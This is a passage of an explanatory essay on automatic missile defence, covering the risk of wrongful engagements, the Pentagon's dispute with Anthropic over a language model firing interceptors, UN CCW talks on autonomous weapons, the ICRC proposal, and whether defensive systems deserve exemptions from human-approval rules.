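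That lower figure leaves out other kinds of mistake. Countries launch satellites and test missiles far more often than they attack one another with long-range missiles, and all of these launches produce a hot, climbing rocket. Without other evidence of an attack, the hostile share of such launches would be close to zero. Ninety seconds after launch, the rocket is also still near the country that launched it. Shooting down a Chinese satellite launcher could look to China like the start of a war, so a wrongful engagement may do much more harm than the debris, which would endanger few people. If a wrongful engagement were 20 times as bad as a missed attack, automatic fire would be better only when at least 95% of flagged launches were hostile.

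A faster response also doesn't address Anthropic's point about reliability. A computer that mistakes a satellite launcher for a missile will do so whether it responds in one second or 90. Michael would need to show that the computer can tell them apart, or that commanders would enable automatic fire only when other evidence already pointed to an attack.

Phalanx has fired automatically for decades using simple checks of speed and heading, so the example does not show that the Pentagon needs a language model such as Claude to fire the interceptor. A system with fixed criteria is easier to test and faster, though it may handle decoys or an unfamiliar rocket badly. A language model might be more useful earlier, when officers would have time to question its answer, for instance in gathering signs that an attack was likely.

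The Pentagon's general assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions is hard to reconcile with Michael's argument. Under that assurance, an orbital interceptor could fire by itself only if shooting down another country's rocket didn't count as a critical decision.

### How do the UN talks treat missile defence?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

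The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets out the position the convention's group of government experts had reached by December 2025. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in to do those tasks. Automatic missile defences fit that description, and the draft did not exempt them, though it left room for governments to exclude some types of system later.

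Of the weapons that fit the description, the draft would ban only those whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For the rest, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments would achieve this partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and by making sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time.

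A battery at a port could meet those limits fairly easily. Its commander can restrict automatic fire to fast objects heading for the port, let the permission expire after a set time, and cap the number of interceptors. The limits would be harder to apply to orbital interceptors because they circle the earth. An area limit would have to cover the places where they may hit a rocket, which lie over or near other countries.

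In September 2026 the group's chair made it harder to claim that defensive weapons fall outside the text. He told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered proposals to define it by purpose or function but had not adopted them. He also distinguished, as the Pentagon does, between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the machine selects.

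Turkey put a different emphasis on record at that meeting. It understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had authorized beforehand. It also didn't accept that human judgement and control require someone to direct the weapon at every moment. Turkey's reading would suit most existing missile defences and doesn't conflict with the chair's, since a ship's automatic gun can fit the description and still be lawful under the limits its captain set.

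The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations record of their chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. The report kept a description of these weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. But Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and ethics. Reliability was Anthropic's main concern, and the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns of 2003 show why it matters for missile defence.

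Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to stress what was cut from the text. Reuters also reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, The Straits Times). The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

The convention's members met again in November for a review conference. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding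 Agreement* reports. All three have reason to protect their freedom to defend against missiles automatically, but the reported positions don't show that missile defence caused the split.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome. Before the September session, the ICRC (2026) had proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves. A hostile missile clearly meets that definition, so a battery that fires only at missiles would seem to face restrictions rather than a ban. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable, which could include a battery whose computer repeatedly misidentifies aircraft as missiles.

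| | Legal force | What people must do | Automatic defence against missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Binds the Pentagon | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement | Permitted, with a lighter review for supervised local defence |
| UN draft, December 2025 | None | Exercise judgement and control that suit the context | Apparently permitted within general limits, with no exemption |
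| ICRC proposal, 2026 | None | Keep control over the use of force | Apparently permitted, if predictable and aimed only at military objects |

Neither these positions nor existing law requires a person to approve each missile interception, but the law does apply to defence. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts violence against an enemy as an attack whether it is used in offence or defence, so a crew defending a port must still try to distinguish a missile from an airliner. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directive also requires operators to obey the law of war.

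### Should defence get an exception?

The best argument for exempting missile defence from a requirement for human approval is that it lacks much of what makes autonomous weapons frightening. The intended target is uncrewed, the defended place is known, and the weapon fires only when something approaches. Engineers can also write fairly simple rules about the speed and direction of targets. When the operator has too little time to approve an interception, requiring approval leaves people in the defended area unprotected without giving the operator a real choice.

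A country that can't fire automatically might also do something worse, because its commanders could feel pressure to destroy enemy launchers before they fire. The American exemption wouldn't cover such strikes, since it applies only to intercepting attacks. By making interception easier, an exemption like this may give armed forces a reason to prefer it to striking first.

However, a rule that permits fire only at equipment doesn't protect an aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as a missile. In 2003, Patriot crews who thought they were defending themselves against missiles killed three friendly airmen. Wrongful engagements in defence are the best-documented failures of automated weapons, which is a reason against relaxing the checks on defensive use.

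The word "defensive" can also be applied broadly. A government could use it for a gun on a ship, a battery outside a port or a ring of interceptors above another country's launch sites. The UN group avoids this problem by focusing on what a system can do, so a government can't exempt a weapon by describing its purpose differently. But this approach puts a simple, well-tested gun in the same category as a drone that hunts for targets across a wide area, and negotiators then have to write limits that make sense for both.

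People making these arguments often confuse two exceptions. One lets the weapon fire without approval when there is no time to get it. The other, in the American directive, exempts the weapon from a review by senior officials. A short decision window supports only the first, because the review takes place before development and before the weapon enters service, so skipping it gives an operator no more time to respond to a missile.

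Supporters of the lighter review can argue that procurement delays also cause deaths. If an enemy fields a new missile, a battery may need new software within weeks, and armed forces have long experience with local defences. These are fair reasons to speed up small changes to a system that officials already know well. They are much weaker for an orbital interceptor, which would be a new weapon with no combat record, and the directive already allows a waiver for it in an emergency.
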